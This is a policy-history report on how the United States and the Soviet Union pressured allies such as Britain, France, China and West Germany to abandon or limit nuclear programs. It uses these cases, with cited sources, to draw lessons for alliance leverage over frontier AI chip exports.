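# How patrons have pressed allies to give up strategic technology programs, and what follows for frontier AI

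## What a patron can offer, withhold and threaten

In an alliance between unequal states, the stronger state, or patron, usually protects the weaker one or supplies things it could not easily get elsewhere, and expects a say in what technology the ally builds. Since 1945 the United States has pressed allies to drop or shrink programs for nuclear weapons, missiles, fighter aircraft, rockets and navigation satellites. The Soviet Union put similar pressure on China and its Warsaw Pact allies in Eastern Europe over nuclear weapons. Some of the programs stopped, some slowed down, and some went ahead, with or without the patron's consent. Patrons could now apply the same pressure over frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the best capability of their time. An ally that wants to train its own frontier models needs advanced chips, and many of those are covered by American export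 controls, which require a government license before an item can leave the country.

Nuclear weapons supply most of the cases and most of the scholarship, so the vocabulary for this kind of pressure comes largely from there.

### Why an ally wants its own

States are usually said to seek nuclear weapons out of fear. In the standard account, which Sagan (1996) sets out and then criticizes in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, a state that faces a nuclear-armed rival builds a bomb or, if it is too weak to do so, relies on an ally that has one. No treaty can remove the doubt about whether that ally would retaliate on the state's behalf, because doing so would invite a strike on itself. *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (Gerzhoy 2015) counts twelve of the twenty-seven states under American protection during the Cold War that explored or pursued nuclear weapons anyway. *Article Review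 50* (Miller 2016), a review of Gerzhoy's study, notes that the twelve include South Korea, Taiwan, France, Britain and West Germany, which all hosted large American forces and American nuclear weapons. If protection alone were enough to stop allies from seeking nuclear weapons, it should have stopped these five.

Sagan thought that fear explains some weapons programs well and others badly. Programs also benefit domestic groups such as nuclear laboratories, branches of the armed forces and politicians short of votes. India's prime minister approved the 1974 nuclear test when her support was at a record low, and her defense minister reportedly heard of the final decision ten days before the test. A government can also want a weapon for prestige, because it believes a modern state has to have one, like a flag or a national airline.

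A later study, *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, argues against Sagan that security concerns underlie the motives of domestic politics and prestige. The dispute is hard to settle, partly because leaders have every reason to say afterwards that they acted for national security, and historians can nearly always find a threat from around the same time. The answer matters a good deal to a patron, because a promise of troops can ease an ally's fear of attack but does nothing to protect a laboratory's budget.

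An ally may also want a program partly to trade it away. Miller raises the possibility that some clients use nuclear work to extract aid or firmer commitments. This is risky, since work visible enough for the patron to notice may also lead an enemy to attack the program before the client can trade it away.

### Why a patron objects

It isn't obvious that a patron should object to an ally acquiring nuclear weapons. *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) sets out the argument that if these weapons deter attack but are useless for winning wars, their spread should make governments more careful. Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of international relations, also argued that American opposition would not stop a country that felt insecure enough to want a bomb. A nuclear-armed ally might also cost less to defend.

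Washington did not act on this advice. Gavin (2015) argues in *Strategies of Inhibition* that the United States worked against the spread of nuclear weapons to "friend and foe alike", to protect itself from nuclear attack and to keep its freedom of action. Panda, Narang and Vaddi (2025) argue in *Nuclear Proliferation Will Haunt ‘America First’* that an ally with its own bomb limits that freedom because it needs its patron less and listens to it less. It can start a crisis that the patron then has to join or calm down, as they say happened with Britain, France and Israel in 1956 and with Israel again in 1973. Other countries also copy it. A South Korean bomb, for example, would tempt Japan, Taiwan, Poland and Saudi Arabia to build their own.

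Narang and Vaddi wrote their essay to persuade the Trump administration, and both worked on nuclear policy under President Biden, so it is not a neutral survey. But what a patron's officials believe is a better guide to what it will do than whether they are right. Those beliefs took time to form. Panda and colleagues date serious American thinking about allied nuclear weapons only to the early 1960s, after France had pursued its own.

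Of these worries, only the nuclear crisis is specific to nuclear weapons. An ally with its own satellites or AI models also needs its patron less, and its neighbors may want their own.

### Fuel, inspections and the 1968 treaty

Patrons and allies have often quarreled over fuel rather than bombs. A nuclear weapon needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and reprocessing chemically separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. Both processes have civil uses, and a plant built to serve power stations can later serve a weapons program. A state can therefore hedge by formally renouncing the bomb while keeping the skills and materials to start again.

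Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states that had already tested nuclear weapons agreed not to share the technology, and the rest agreed not to acquire it. In return, the treaty promised help with civil nuclear power and good-faith disarmament talks with no deadline. Carl Robichaud, writing in Asterisk, likens the early treaty to a white picket fence. France and China stayed out at first, as did Israel, India and Pakistan. Membership has since grown to about 191 states, but any of them can leave on three months' notice. Under the security account that Sagan describes, members benefit from their neighbors' restraint, since each state would like to be the only nuclear power in its region but knows it probably can't be, and holds back as long as its neighbors do.

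Safeguards are inspections of civil nuclear sites by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under a basic agreement, the state declares which sites and materials the inspectors will see. Iraq used that rule to hide a weapons program until the 1990s. The agency then drew up an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access but binds only the states that accept it, about 140 by Robichaud's count. From 1974, exporting countries also kept a "trigger list" of items they would supply only under safeguards, and they formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their sales.

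### Four levers and four outcomes

A patron has four means of pressure. The first is a security guarantee, a promise to defend the ally, often backed by troops or nuclear weapons on the ally's soil. In April 2023 the United States offered South Korea closer consultation on nuclear matters and more visible deployments, and Seoul repeated its pledge to stay non-nuclear. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023), in *The End of Inhibition?*, interpret this as Washington having to "pay more" for the same restraint. The second is technology denial, which means refusing to supply what a program needs or stopping others from supplying it. Just after the Second World War, the United States cut off the nuclear cooperation it had promised Britain, its partner in building the first atomic bombs.

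Intelligence lets the patron find a program while there is still time to act. South Korea ran a secret weapons program in the 1970s until Washington discovered it and pressed Seoul to cancel it. Lastly, the patron can make threats, the most severe of which within an alliance is the abandonment threat, a warning that protection will end if the ally continues. President Kennedy threatened to pull all American troops out of Europe unless West Germany scaled back its security cooperation with France.

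Pressure of this kind can end in four ways.

| Outcome | What became of the program | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Halted | It ended | Taiwan's nuclear weapons program |
| Limited | It went on within agreed bounds | Iran's nuclear work under the 2015 agreement |
| Tolerated | The patron accepted it, usually in return for limits or silence | Israel's undeclared arsenal |
| Failed | It went on against continued pressure | France's bomb |

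The 2015 deal with Iran is a clear example of the type, although Iran is an adversary rather than an ally. "Failed" means that the pressure failed, as it did with France, whose program succeeded. "Halted" can mean a temporary stop if the ally is hedging.

### When does an ally stop?

One line of arithmetic holds most of this together. It is a teaching device. Nobody has measured these quantities, and no cabinet works them out. The ally stops if

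**B < q × r × L + G**

- B is the program's net value to the ally, after its costs.
- q is the chance that the patron discovers the program in time.
- r is the chance that the patron, having discovered it, carries out its threat.
- L is the ally's loss if that happens.
- G is the value of what the patron offers for stopping.

An ally gets B minus the expected punishment, q × r × L, if it carries on, and G if it stops. Stopping is the better choice when G > B − q × r × L, which is the same as G + q × r × L > B.

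Intelligence raises q. A new guarantee, offered on condition that the program ends, adds to G. Guarantees already in force lower B, because the ally has less need of its own insurance, and raise L, because it has more to lose. This fits Gerzhoy's argument that whether threats succeed depends on how heavily the client relies on its patron for defense. A second great power willing to step in lowers L, and Anderson and colleagues think such alternatives are becoming easier to find.

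Denial lowers B. Without foreign reactors, parts or training, a program costs more, takes longer and may never deliver, so it is worth less to the ally even before any threat is made. A slower program also leaves more time for others to discover it. Cutting off civil supplies as a punishment belongs in L instead.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program is worth 40 to an ally, that the patron has an even chance of finding it in time, and that the patron offers a package worth 10 for stopping. The patron also threatens to end the alliance, in which case the ally would lose 200. Because the patron has bases in the country and other allies are watching, the ally puts the chance that the patron would carry out the threat at one in ten. The right-hand side is then 0.5 × 0.1 × 200 + 10 = 20. This is half of the program's value to the ally, so the ally continues the program.

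Now suppose the patron threatens only to stop reactor fuel and export loans. The ally would lose 80, less than half as much as before, but it thinks there is an eight in ten chance that the patron would carry out the threat. The total is 0.5 × 0.8 × 80 + 10 = 42, which is more than B, at 40, so the ally stops. Without the offer of 10, the total would be 32 and the threat would fail. The larger threat could also have worked if the ally had thought the chance of it being carried out was above three in ten. Alternatively, the patron could have kept the original threat and used denial against the program. If denial had cut B from 40 to 18, the original total of 20 would have been enough.

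Among other simplifications, the device treats the ally as one person, but the loss would fall on a whole country, while a good part of B may go to a few laboratories and ministries. It also assumes that r is known, but Miller suggests that West Germany may not have expected such harsh pressure, because the United States had no firm reputation for punishing nuclear programs until the 1970s.

### The double credibility problem

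The discussion so far has assumed that an ally that stops its program is certain to escape punishment, but real allies can't count on that. In Gerzhoy's theory, as Miller summarizes it, a patron has to convince an ally of two things: that protection will end if the program continues, and that it will last if the program stops. The first makes the second harder to believe, because a patron that proves it could walk away confirms the fear that often led the ally to start the program.

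*The Art of Coercion*, a book on nuclear bargaining between adversaries, describes a similar problem called the assurance dilemma, in which whatever makes a threat more believable tends to make the promise not to carry it out less believable. The economist Thomas Schelling had argued decades earlier that a threat coerces only if the target can avoid the pain by complying. In the 1990s, Iraq's leaders came to think that no amount of compliance would lift the sanctions on them, and Saddam Hussein told his advisers that the choice was "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". An adversary has to promise only to refrain from doing harm, but a patron that threatens to withdraw protection has to make the much larger promise to defend its ally for decades to come.

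Let s be the chance that the ally suffers the loss L even if it stops. The right-hand side then shrinks by s × L. In the reactor fuel case, an s of one in ten reduces it from 42 to 34, and the ally resumes its program. Larger threats lose more of their persuasive force, so a one-in-ten chance of losing an alliance worth 200 removes 20 points.

It is not entirely clear what would make the promise believable. Gerzhoy points to troop deployments and consultation on military strategy, but Miller reasonably asks how many troops and what sort of consultation. Anderson and colleagues focus on American politics, arguing that growing partisan division has made the promise harder to believe. An ally gives up a weapon that might serve it indefinitely, so it has to expect the next several presidents to keep the bargain.

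According to Panda and colleagues, by March 2025 President Trump had said openly that allies could no longer rely on America as their ultimate protector, and Poland's prime minister had raised the possibility of a Polish bomb. This doubt weakens both the patron's threat to withdraw protection and its promise to keep it in return for good behavior, because protection that may vanish anyway is worth less. The patron still has some leverage. Panda and colleagues point out that Poland or South Korea would be open to sabotage or air strikes while building a bomb, and might have no American protection during that time.

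## Withdrawing help from Britain, France and China, 1946 to 1968

Britain, China and France all built nuclear weapons after a patron refused to help them or stopped helping. Critics of technology denial cite these cases as proof that it backfires, since an ally that can't buy something will learn to make it. They are partly right, but denial can delay a program, raise its cost or leave the ally resentful for decades even if it neither caused the program nor made the ally more independent in the end.

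### Britain: cut off, then supplied

British scientists worked on the American atomic bomb during the Second World War, and in September 1944 President Roosevelt promised Winston Churchill that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat. Few members of Congress knew about the promise. In August 1946 President Truman signed the McMahon Act, which barred Americans from passing information about nuclear weapons to any foreign country, including Britain.

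The act could not take back what the British already knew. About twenty of their scientists had worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, and one of them, William Penney, went on to lead the British program. A secret cabinet committee approved the program in January 1947. Its motives included fear of the Soviet Union and the pride that Sagan describes. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, had told colleagues a few months earlier that Britain needed a bomb with a Union Jack on top of it.

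Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952, five years and nine months after the committee's decision. It had to build its own reactors and plutonium plant while food was still rationed, duplicating work the United States had already paid for. American help would surely have saved time, though it is hard to say how much.

Cooperation resumed after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. In 1958 Congress amended the law so that an ally could receive weapons information if it had already made substantial progress alone, which in practice meant Britain. This gave other allies that wanted American help a reason to continue their own weapons programs. Before the first French test, Secretary of State Christian Herter reminded colleagues that Congress had meant to exclude France until it showed "more than a capability for shooting off a single nuclear bomb", according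 to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 422d Meeting of the National Security Council*.

Once help was available, Britain willingly gave up much of its independence. It adopted an American warhead design, and in 1960 it canceled its own long-range missile, Blue Streak, because the United States had agreed to sell it Skybolt, a missile launched from bombers. In late 1962 Washington canceled Skybolt as too expensive and unreliable. That left Britain's bombers with no future weapon, and some American officials saw a chance to let the British nuclear force lapse. But President Kennedy met Prime Minister Harold Macmillan at Nassau in the Bahamas that December and agreed to sell Britain Polaris, a submarine-launched missile. Britain would build the submarines and warheads and assign them to NATO, but could use them alone if its supreme national interests were at stake.

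In this report's terms, the United States tolerated the British program in return for limits. Britain kept a nuclear force under its own command but got its missiles from the United States, and still does.

### China: the plans leave with the experts

In January 1955, China's leaders decided to build a bomb, while the Soviet Union was their main ally and supplier. Soviet geologists helped them look for uranium, and Soviet engineers supplied a research reactor. In October 1957, Moscow also promised a prototype bomb, technical data and missiles.

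Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, soon reconsidered. He was negotiating a nuclear test ban with the United States, and Mao Zedong's 1958 shelling of islands held by Taiwan had alarmed him. In June 1959 Moscow wrote that it would not hand over the prototype. In the summer of 1960, as the quarrel between the two Communist parties became public, Moscow recalled its roughly 1,400 experts from every branch of Chinese industry, and many took their blueprints with them.

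After the Soviet Union withdrew its help, China still had Soviet missiles to copy, Soviet-trained engineers, and an unfinished uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou, for which much of the Soviet equipment had already arrived. China finished the plant and used the uranium in its first nuclear test, in October 1964. The Chinese called the bomb project "596", after the date of the Soviet refusal, June 1959.

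It is uncertain how long the Soviet withdrawal delayed China's first nuclear test. In December 1960, American intelligence thought the test would most likely happen in 1963, but possibly in 1962 or 1964, depending on how much the Soviets had helped. That range suggests that the withdrawal delayed the test by one or two years. But the withdrawal coincided with the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward, which would have slowed any large industrial project, so even this estimate probably overstates the withdrawal's effect.

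### France and the directive of 1964

France had been working toward a bomb since at least 1954 and tested one in the Sahara in February 1960. After Nassau, Kennedy offered Polaris to France on similar terms. President Charles de Gaulle refused, partly because France had neither the submarines nor a warhead to fit the missile, and partly because he would not commit his force to NATO, either directly or through the multilateral nuclear fleet that the United States was promoting.

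Washington had already been turning down French requests, including one for a missile guidance system in 1958 and 1959 (Mounier-Kuhn, *Les supercalculateurs*, 2013). In April 1964 the White House made the policy a formal order. *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (NSAM 294, 1964) barred departments from assisting a French nuclear warhead or strategic delivery system. It covered private sales as well as exchanges between governments, and it applied to anything likely to help by "significantly affecting timing, quality or costs". It also ruled out help that would identify the United States as a major supplier, even if the technical benefit was small. The order exempted forces that were assigned to NATO except in a supreme national emergency, the terms Britain had accepted at Nassau.

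Officials then had to decide which sales mattered enough to block. A note filed with *Agenda for luncheon meeting, May 5, 1964* (1964) records a decision to keep selling France a Pratt & Whitney jet engine even though it would improve the French nuclear force. Later that year the French asked for 63 kilograms of enriched uranium under a 1959 agreement. In *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President’s Special Assistant*, Rusk urged quick approval. He wrote that refusing would cause the French "only minor technical inconvenience", but that they would probably see it as breaking a firm commitment.

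Rusk found it harder to decide on two sales of American computers that were pending at the same time. No agreement between governments covered them, so he had to judge whether blocking them would hold back the French weapons program enough to justify interfering with private trade. He asked for more time.

### What the computers were for

The buyer was the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique, or CEA, the French atomic energy agency, which ran both civil research and weapons design. Its designers could not see inside an exploding bomb, so they simulated it. Such a simulation divides space into small cells and time into short steps, then calculates conditions in every cell at each step. CEA's *Tera La saga des supercalculateurs*, a brochure about the agency's more recent machines, explains why this takes so much computing power. A problem that needs 1,000 cells in one dimension needs a million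 in two and a billion in three. Each added dimension multiplies the work by 1,000, and if computers double in power every eighteen months, they take about fifteen years to become that much faster.

The CEA already had an IBM Stretch, among the most powerful computers of the early 1960s, but it wanted the Control Data 6600, which was about three times as fast. The 6600 would have allowed three times as many trial runs in a week, or a two-dimensional grid with about 1.7 times as many cells along each side (the square root of three). This gain would have been useful, but far too small for a three-dimensional grid.

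Mounier-Kuhn dates the refusal of an export license to May 1965, though other accounts place it a year later. In October 1966 Michel Debré, the French finance minister, and Henry Fowler, the US treasury secretary, reached a compromise that let the civil side of the CEA buy large American computers while the ban remained for its weapons division. The civil side received a Control Data 6600 in October 1967 and a large IBM machine in 1968. The deal depended on keeping the agency's civil and weapons branches apart. American chip controls raise the same difficulty of selling a general-purpose machine for only some uses.

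The restriction was narrow. According to Mounier-Kuhn, France had 148 large computers of all makes by 1969, more than any country except the United States.

### How much time did the refusal cost?

France took much longer than the other nuclear powers to get from a fission bomb to a thermonuclear (hydrogen) bomb. The dates below come from Billaud, who ran the weapons design center at Limeil, near Paris, from 1962 to 1966 and later wrote a history of the French program.

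| Country | First fission test | First thermonuclear test | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7 years 3 months |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | August 1953 | 4 years |
| Britain | October 1952 | May 1957 | 4 years 7 months |
| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 2 years 8 months |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8 years 6 months |

Billaud blames the gap mostly on his own government rather than on the missing computers. The Defense Ministry, short of money because of the war in Algeria, refused to fund thermonuclear research. In May 1963 de Gaulle confirmed the choice of fission weapons for the planned submarines. He changed his mind only when he realized that China might overtake France, and in January 1966 he demanded a thermonuclear test by 1968.

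Computing time caused one serious quarrel at Limeil. In June 1965 the head of the fusion branch wanted every available machine for a new simulation program, which he thought was the only sure way to solve the problem. Billaud believed they lacked a workable idea, and he removed the branch head. Billaud then lost his own post in March 1966 under pressure from above. A young engineer, Michel Carayol, found the key idea in April 1967, before the new American machine arrived, but senior managers paid it little attention until a conference that September. A tip from a foreign source also helped the program.

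Billaud counts the "powerful computers, of U.S. origin" that his laboratory already had among its advantages. He had reasons to be hard on the ministers who pushed him out, but a shortage of American computers would have been an even better excuse for his laboratory, and he doesn't use it.

The refusal also cannot have delayed the central idea by more than 23 months, the time from May 1965 to April 1967, or 11 months if the license was refused in 1966. The actual delay was probably much shorter, perhaps a few months, because the laboratory spent part of that period on designs that did not work and then neglected the one that did. A faster machine might also have shortened the detailed calculations before the 1968 test, but the five months of neglect after Carayol's discovery had by then likely caused a longer delay.

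Other refusals were more expensive for allies. The United States would not share its enrichment technology, so France had to build its own plant at Pierrelatte to make uranium for weapons, and the plant did not begin full production until 1967.

### Secret help in the 1970s

After de Gaulle left office in 1969, Washington began to help the French nuclear program it had tried to hinder, starting with safety. Rogers (1971), in *Cable from William P. Rogers to American Embassy Paris*, passed on details of a proposed exchange on nuclear safety. French requests soon grew. Spiers (1972), in *Memorandum from Ronald I Spiers to John N. Irwin II*, complained that the Pentagon was hiding from the State Department its technical talks with a French delegation, and may have promised the visitors sensitive missile technology. In 1973 the White House approved giving France information on Soviet missile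 defenses and limited help with protecting missiles against nuclear effects, as Kissinger told the defense secretary in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*.

By early 1975 the French wanted help with warhead design and permission to test their own devices in Nevada. President Ford did not go that far, but in *Memorandum From President Ford to Secretary of Defense Schlesinger* he authorized help with the design, guidance and propellants of France's next submarine missile, the M-4. This help could include ways to release several warheads from one missile, but not the technology for aiming each at a separate target.

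The computer ban was still in force. *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, by Lodal and Sonnenfeldt, described the resulting confusion in 1975. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, had told the French that he would look favorably on a request for a Control Data 7600, the successor to the 6600, and they had ordered one for weapons design. Export licensing officials balked, because their only written guidance was NSAM 294 and the 1966 compromise. IBM was furious, since the government had consistently told it that such sales were forbidden. Meanwhile, both governments were looking for a cover story for the missile talks.

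Some officials wanted to make the sale conditional on France signing the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt thought this hopeless, because one computer was worth far less to France than its freedom to test. They also doubted that the sale would do much to restrain France from selling nuclear technology abroad. Kissinger turned down their proposal to seek the president's approval for the sale, but the following May he asked for an exception himself. In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford*, he argued that a refusal might slow French weapons work "somewhat" without stopping it, and would endanger both military cooperation and France's move to underground testing. He was also more hopeful than his staff that the sale would make France more cooperative on exports of reprocessing plants.

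Ford marked no decision on the memorandum, but he had no doubts about the wider program of help. When Donald Rumsfeld, by then defense secretary, asked for a review, Ford told Kissinger that he had made his decision "and it is right", according to the State Department's *France, 1973–1976*. Denying France help had not changed French policy, and the United States had come to tolerate it.

### Did denial provoke autonomy?

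The order of events contradicts that claim in two of the cases. China chose to build a bomb before Moscow promised one, let alone withdrew the promise, and France had already tested when Washington issued NSAM 294. Britain fits better, since its formal decision came five months after the McMahon Act, but its government had already approved a reactor to make plutonium in December 1945. All three governments wanted the bomb badly enough to continue when denial made it harder to build. In the previous section's terms, denial lowered B, the program's value to the ally, but not by enough. It also came late, after the ally had gained trained people or half-built plants. These cases provide little evidence about an ally that starts with neither, or about denial combined with a credible threat to withdraw protection.

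Denying help forced Britain, France and China to build things they might otherwise have bought. Whether they kept building them depended on what the patron offered later. Britain had made its own warheads and was developing its own missile, but it gave up both for American designs once Washington would share them. France refused a similar bargain and kept its own missile industry, but even France returned in the 1970s with a long list of requests.

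The best evidence for lasting resentment and a push toward autonomy is the Plan Calcul, the program for a national computer industry that de Gaulle's government launched in 1966. The refusal of the Control Data machine angered French officials and helped make the case for the program, but it was not the only cause. The American company General Electric had taken control of Bull, the leading French computer maker, in 1964, and government committees were already reporting on the industry's weakness in 1965.

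The plan created a new company, the Compagnie internationale pour l'informatique (CII), to make medium-sized business computers, not to replace the computer that Washington had refused. Mounier-Kuhn describes its plans for a very large computer as "très vague". A weapons laboratory that needed a faster machine in 1966 would have waited a long time for a French one. The compromise with Fowler that October did more for the CEA's computing than the plan did.

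The program was a commercial disappointment. The government had wanted CII to be a normal industrial company, but the state ended up as its financier, entrepreneur and customer, according to *Plan Calcul* (2022), a history of the program. In 1973 CII joined with Siemens of Germany and Philips of the Netherlands to form Unidata, a European rival to IBM. Two years later the French government abandoned Unidata and chose to merge CII with Honeywell-Bull, which had an American parent, even though the program had been meant to make France independent of American computer companies. The research institute that the program founded, now called Inria, survives.

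France eventually returned to building supercomputers, but for a different reason. It ended nuclear testing in 1996 and needed simulations to replace the tests. The CEA began designing machines with a French manufacturer so that it could have them permanently and "sans entraves" (without hindrance), a phrase that seems to recall the 1960s. In its brochure, the CEA credits this work with reviving a national industry that sells supercomputers around the world. One machine in the brochure, Tera1000-2, runs on processors from Intel, an American company.

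## West Germany's nuclear option, 1954 to 1975

Britain, China and France kept building the bomb after a patron withdrew its help. West Germany gave up the idea, although American intelligence thought in 1966 that the country could produce enough material for a weapon within two years, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified records. West Germany needed its patron more than the other three did, because it bordered the Soviet bloc, whose ground forces in Central Europe outmatched NATO's. Scholars disagree about whether the United States used this dependence to make West Germany give up the idea.

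### The promise of 1954 and its gaps

In 1954 the Western allies agreed to end their occupation of West Germany, let it rearm and admit it to NATO. In return, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer declared that his country would not produce nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. The negotiators had considered a ban on production in "strategically exposed" areas, but no other government wanted its territory classed as exposed. Adenauer resolved this by accepting a ban that applied to Germany alone, according to a later document in the National Security Archive.

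The promise covered only production on German soil. West Germany could still buy nuclear weapons, help to make them in another country or share control of an ally's. Adenauer also thought the promise could lapse. When President Kennedy asked him about it in November 1961, Adenauer said it held as long as "circumstances remain unchanged", and that John Foster Dulles, the former secretary of state, had agreed with this reading. The State Department investigated in 1962 and could not confirm that Dulles had agreed, according to *Atomic Assurance* (Lanoszka, 2018), a study of American alliances and nuclear weapons.

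### The talks with France and Italy

Adenauer had begun to doubt American protection by 1956. The Eisenhower administration wanted to rely more on nuclear weapons, which cost less than soldiers. A NATO exercise in 1955 had simulated a nuclear war with more than five million West German casualties. In July 1956 the *New York Times* reported that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to cut the US Army by a third. Adenauer complained to Dulles that Europe was losing confidence in the United States. That autumn he predicted in a letter that American troops would leave Germany within four years. He also made Franz Josef Strauss, his minister for atomic affairs, minister of defense.

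In February 1957 Adenauer spoke publicly of producing nuclear weapons with France on French territory, which the 1954 promise allowed. By the end of the year West Germany had quietly joined France and Italy in a weapons project. American officials knew the three governments were working together, but not how far the work involved nuclear weapons. Eisenhower did not object to a German bomb, on the principle of "one main enemy at a time", according to the Wilson Center's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question*, a guide to declassified documents.

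Charles de Gaulle canceled the project in June 1958, soon after returning to power in France. Lanoszka finds no second attempt. From then on West Germany hedged, resisting treaties that would restrict its options while it built up a civil nuclear industry.

### Kennedy and the multilateral force

Unlike Eisenhower, Kennedy firmly opposed a German bomb. According to the Wilson Center documents, he told Peter Thorneycroft, the British defense minister, in September 1962 that if West Germany began a weapons program, the United States would have to reconsider its promise to keep forces in Europe and "might even have to 'haul out'". In January 1963 Adenauer signed a treaty of cooperation with de Gaulle, and Kennedy responded by threatening to pull out of Europe. The West German parliament, the Bundestag, ratified the treaty that May only after adding a preamble that reaffirmed the alliance with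 the United States.

Kennedy feared secret nuclear cooperation between West Germany and France, but American agencies found no sign of it. The German defense minister, Kai-Uwe von Hassel, assured him in February that there would be no nuclear "adventures", alone or with the French. An intelligence estimate in June found no German plans for an independent nuclear force.

Kennedy also offered West Germany a part in the multilateral force (MLF), a proposed NATO fleet armed with nuclear missiles and manned by mixed crews from several countries. This would let West Germans take part in a nuclear force without owning one. Kennedy told the Soviet foreign minister that the MLF was meant partly to make it harder for the Germans to press for their own weapons. In private he was lukewarm about it, and suspected that the Germans might lose interest once they realized "how little they were getting for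 their money", according to Lanoszka.

In the end only West Germany firmly supported the MLF fleet. Britain wanted to keep its own nuclear force, and de Gaulle did not want Western Europe tied more closely to Washington. Smaller allies doubted that the fleet was worth the cost. A Soviet diplomat warned that it would expose West Germany to "the nuclear disease", and as Moscow's position hardened it became clear that the United States could not have both the MLF and a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. President Johnson quietly let the fleet drop between late 1964 and early 1965, and later disavowed it to get the treaty.

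West Germany got a seat on a committee instead of nuclear weapons of its own. In 1966 Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, pushed for a Nuclear Planning Group, in which allies without nuclear weapons could see information about NATO's arsenal and discuss how it might be used. The group could only advise. West Germany also kept its part in the "two-key" system, under which its forces trained to deliver American warheads that stayed under US control. According to the National Security Archive, George McGhee, the American ambassador, called West Germany "actually the third largest nuclear country in the world".

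### Paying for the troops

Six American divisions were based in West Germany, and their spending there drained dollars and gold from the United States. By Lanoszka's figures, the yearly cost in foreign exchange rose from $345 million in 1956 to $749 million in 1962. Under "offset" agreements, West Germany promised to spend similar sums on American weapons.

In October 1963 Secretary of State Dean Rusk said publicly that the divisions would stay as long as they were needed. A day earlier he had told von Hassel privately that their staying depended on the payments. Ludwig Erhard, who replaced Adenauer as chancellor that month, promised to pay in full, but in the first year of the 1964 agreement his government paid $267 million of the $1.14 billion it owed. Over the next two years it cut taxes and expanded welfare programs. In June 1966 Erhard told reporters that Rusk had assured him there was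 no direct link between the troops and the purchases. McGhee pointed out in *Telegram From the Mission in Berlin to the Department of State* that the minutes contained no such assurance.

That September Erhard came to Washington to ask for easier terms. Johnson and McNamara discussed the visit by phone, and neither mentioned German nuclear weapons, according to the State Department's transcript, *Telephone Conversation Between President Johnson and Secretary of Defense McNamara*. McNamara expected the troops to cost $850 million a year in foreign exchange over the next five years, and the Germans were offering to offset $350 million of that. When Johnson asked about pulling all the troops out, McNamara called it "inconceivable", but he thought 55,000 soldiers and half the Air Force could leave, since they could return within two weeks. Both men wanted Erhard to say that he could not afford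 the troops, so that the Germans would appear to have asked for the cut.

Erhard gained little from the trip, and his government, already in trouble, fell the next month. In 1967 the United States, Britain and West Germany agreed that 35,000 American and 5,000 British personnel would leave, and that West Germany would make further payments, partly by buying US Treasury bonds.

West Germany depended on American troops but still did not pay on time, because Washington could credibly threaten only a partial cut, which West Germany could live with. A full withdrawal would have been a disaster for West Germany, but also for NATO. Francis Bator, a White House aide, warned Johnson in *Briefing Memorandum From the President’s Deputy Special Assistant for National Security Affairs* that even sharp British cuts would probably start "an unravelling process". *Stuck Onshore* (2024), a study of why American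 troops stayed in Europe, adds that West Germany could not easily have replaced the troops, because the Soviet Union might have attacked while West Germany was building up its strength. In the terms used earlier, L was very large for a full withdrawal, but r, the chance that the patron would carry it out, was small.

### The fight over the treaty

In the autumn of 1966 American and Soviet negotiators made a breakthrough on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which surprised Bonn. A new coalition took office there soon afterwards, with Kurt Georg Kiesinger, a Christian Democrat, as chancellor and Willy Brandt, a Social Democrat, as foreign minister. Strauss, who led the Christian Democrats' Bavarian sister party, became finance minister. According to the Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969*, Strauss wrote to Kiesinger in February 1967 that he would "fight against"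 the treaty. Other opponents compared it to the 1919 Treaty of Versailles.

Some objections were practical. German industry feared that international inspectors, some of them from the Soviet bloc, would steal its secrets. Lawyers worried that Moscow might use vague wording in the treaty to challenge West Germany's part in NATO's nuclear arrangements. An American briefing paper of April 1967, *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany*, suggested that, more fundamentally, Germans did not want to give up access to nuclear weapons forever while the Soviet Union still blocked reunification. It added that they knew the pressure to sign would be "tremendous".

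American negotiators added several German suggestions to the draft treaty. Euratom, the European Community's atomic agency, would carry out the inspections in West Germany. The treaty would last twenty-five years rather than indefinitely, and Washington stated that a future united Europe could have nuclear weapons if Britain or France belonged to it. Rusk had promised in December 1966 that the treaty would not affect the two-key system or allied nuclear planning.

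These concessions were not enough for Strauss, who threatened to break up the coalition if the government signed the treaty. Brandt wanted to sign because he hoped to improve relations with Eastern Europe, a policy known as Ostpolitik. In July 1968 he told Kiesinger that the policy's credibility depended on the treaty. Moscow often named renouncing nuclear weapons as one of three conditions for better relations, along with accepting Europe's existing borders and recognizing East Germany. According to a record in the National Security Archive, a German diplomat told American officials that Bonn wanted Moscow to accept its signature as meeting the nuclear condition.

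Kiesinger put off the decision on signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty until after the election of September 1969, which made Brandt chancellor. West Germany signed on 28 November and attached several conditions, including that NATO and the American nuclear guarantee continue (Payne, *German Nuclear Independence from Washington?*, 2026). The Bundestag voted on ratification in February 1974, and West Germany completed it in 1975.

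### Did the threats work?

Gerzhoy believes that they did. He argues that a state facing a powerful enemy wants both a protector and a bomb, because even a sincere protector may change its mind later, and that more reassurance can't remove this doubt. The patron therefore needs the paired threat and promise described earlier, and an ally that can't defend itself will give in to them.

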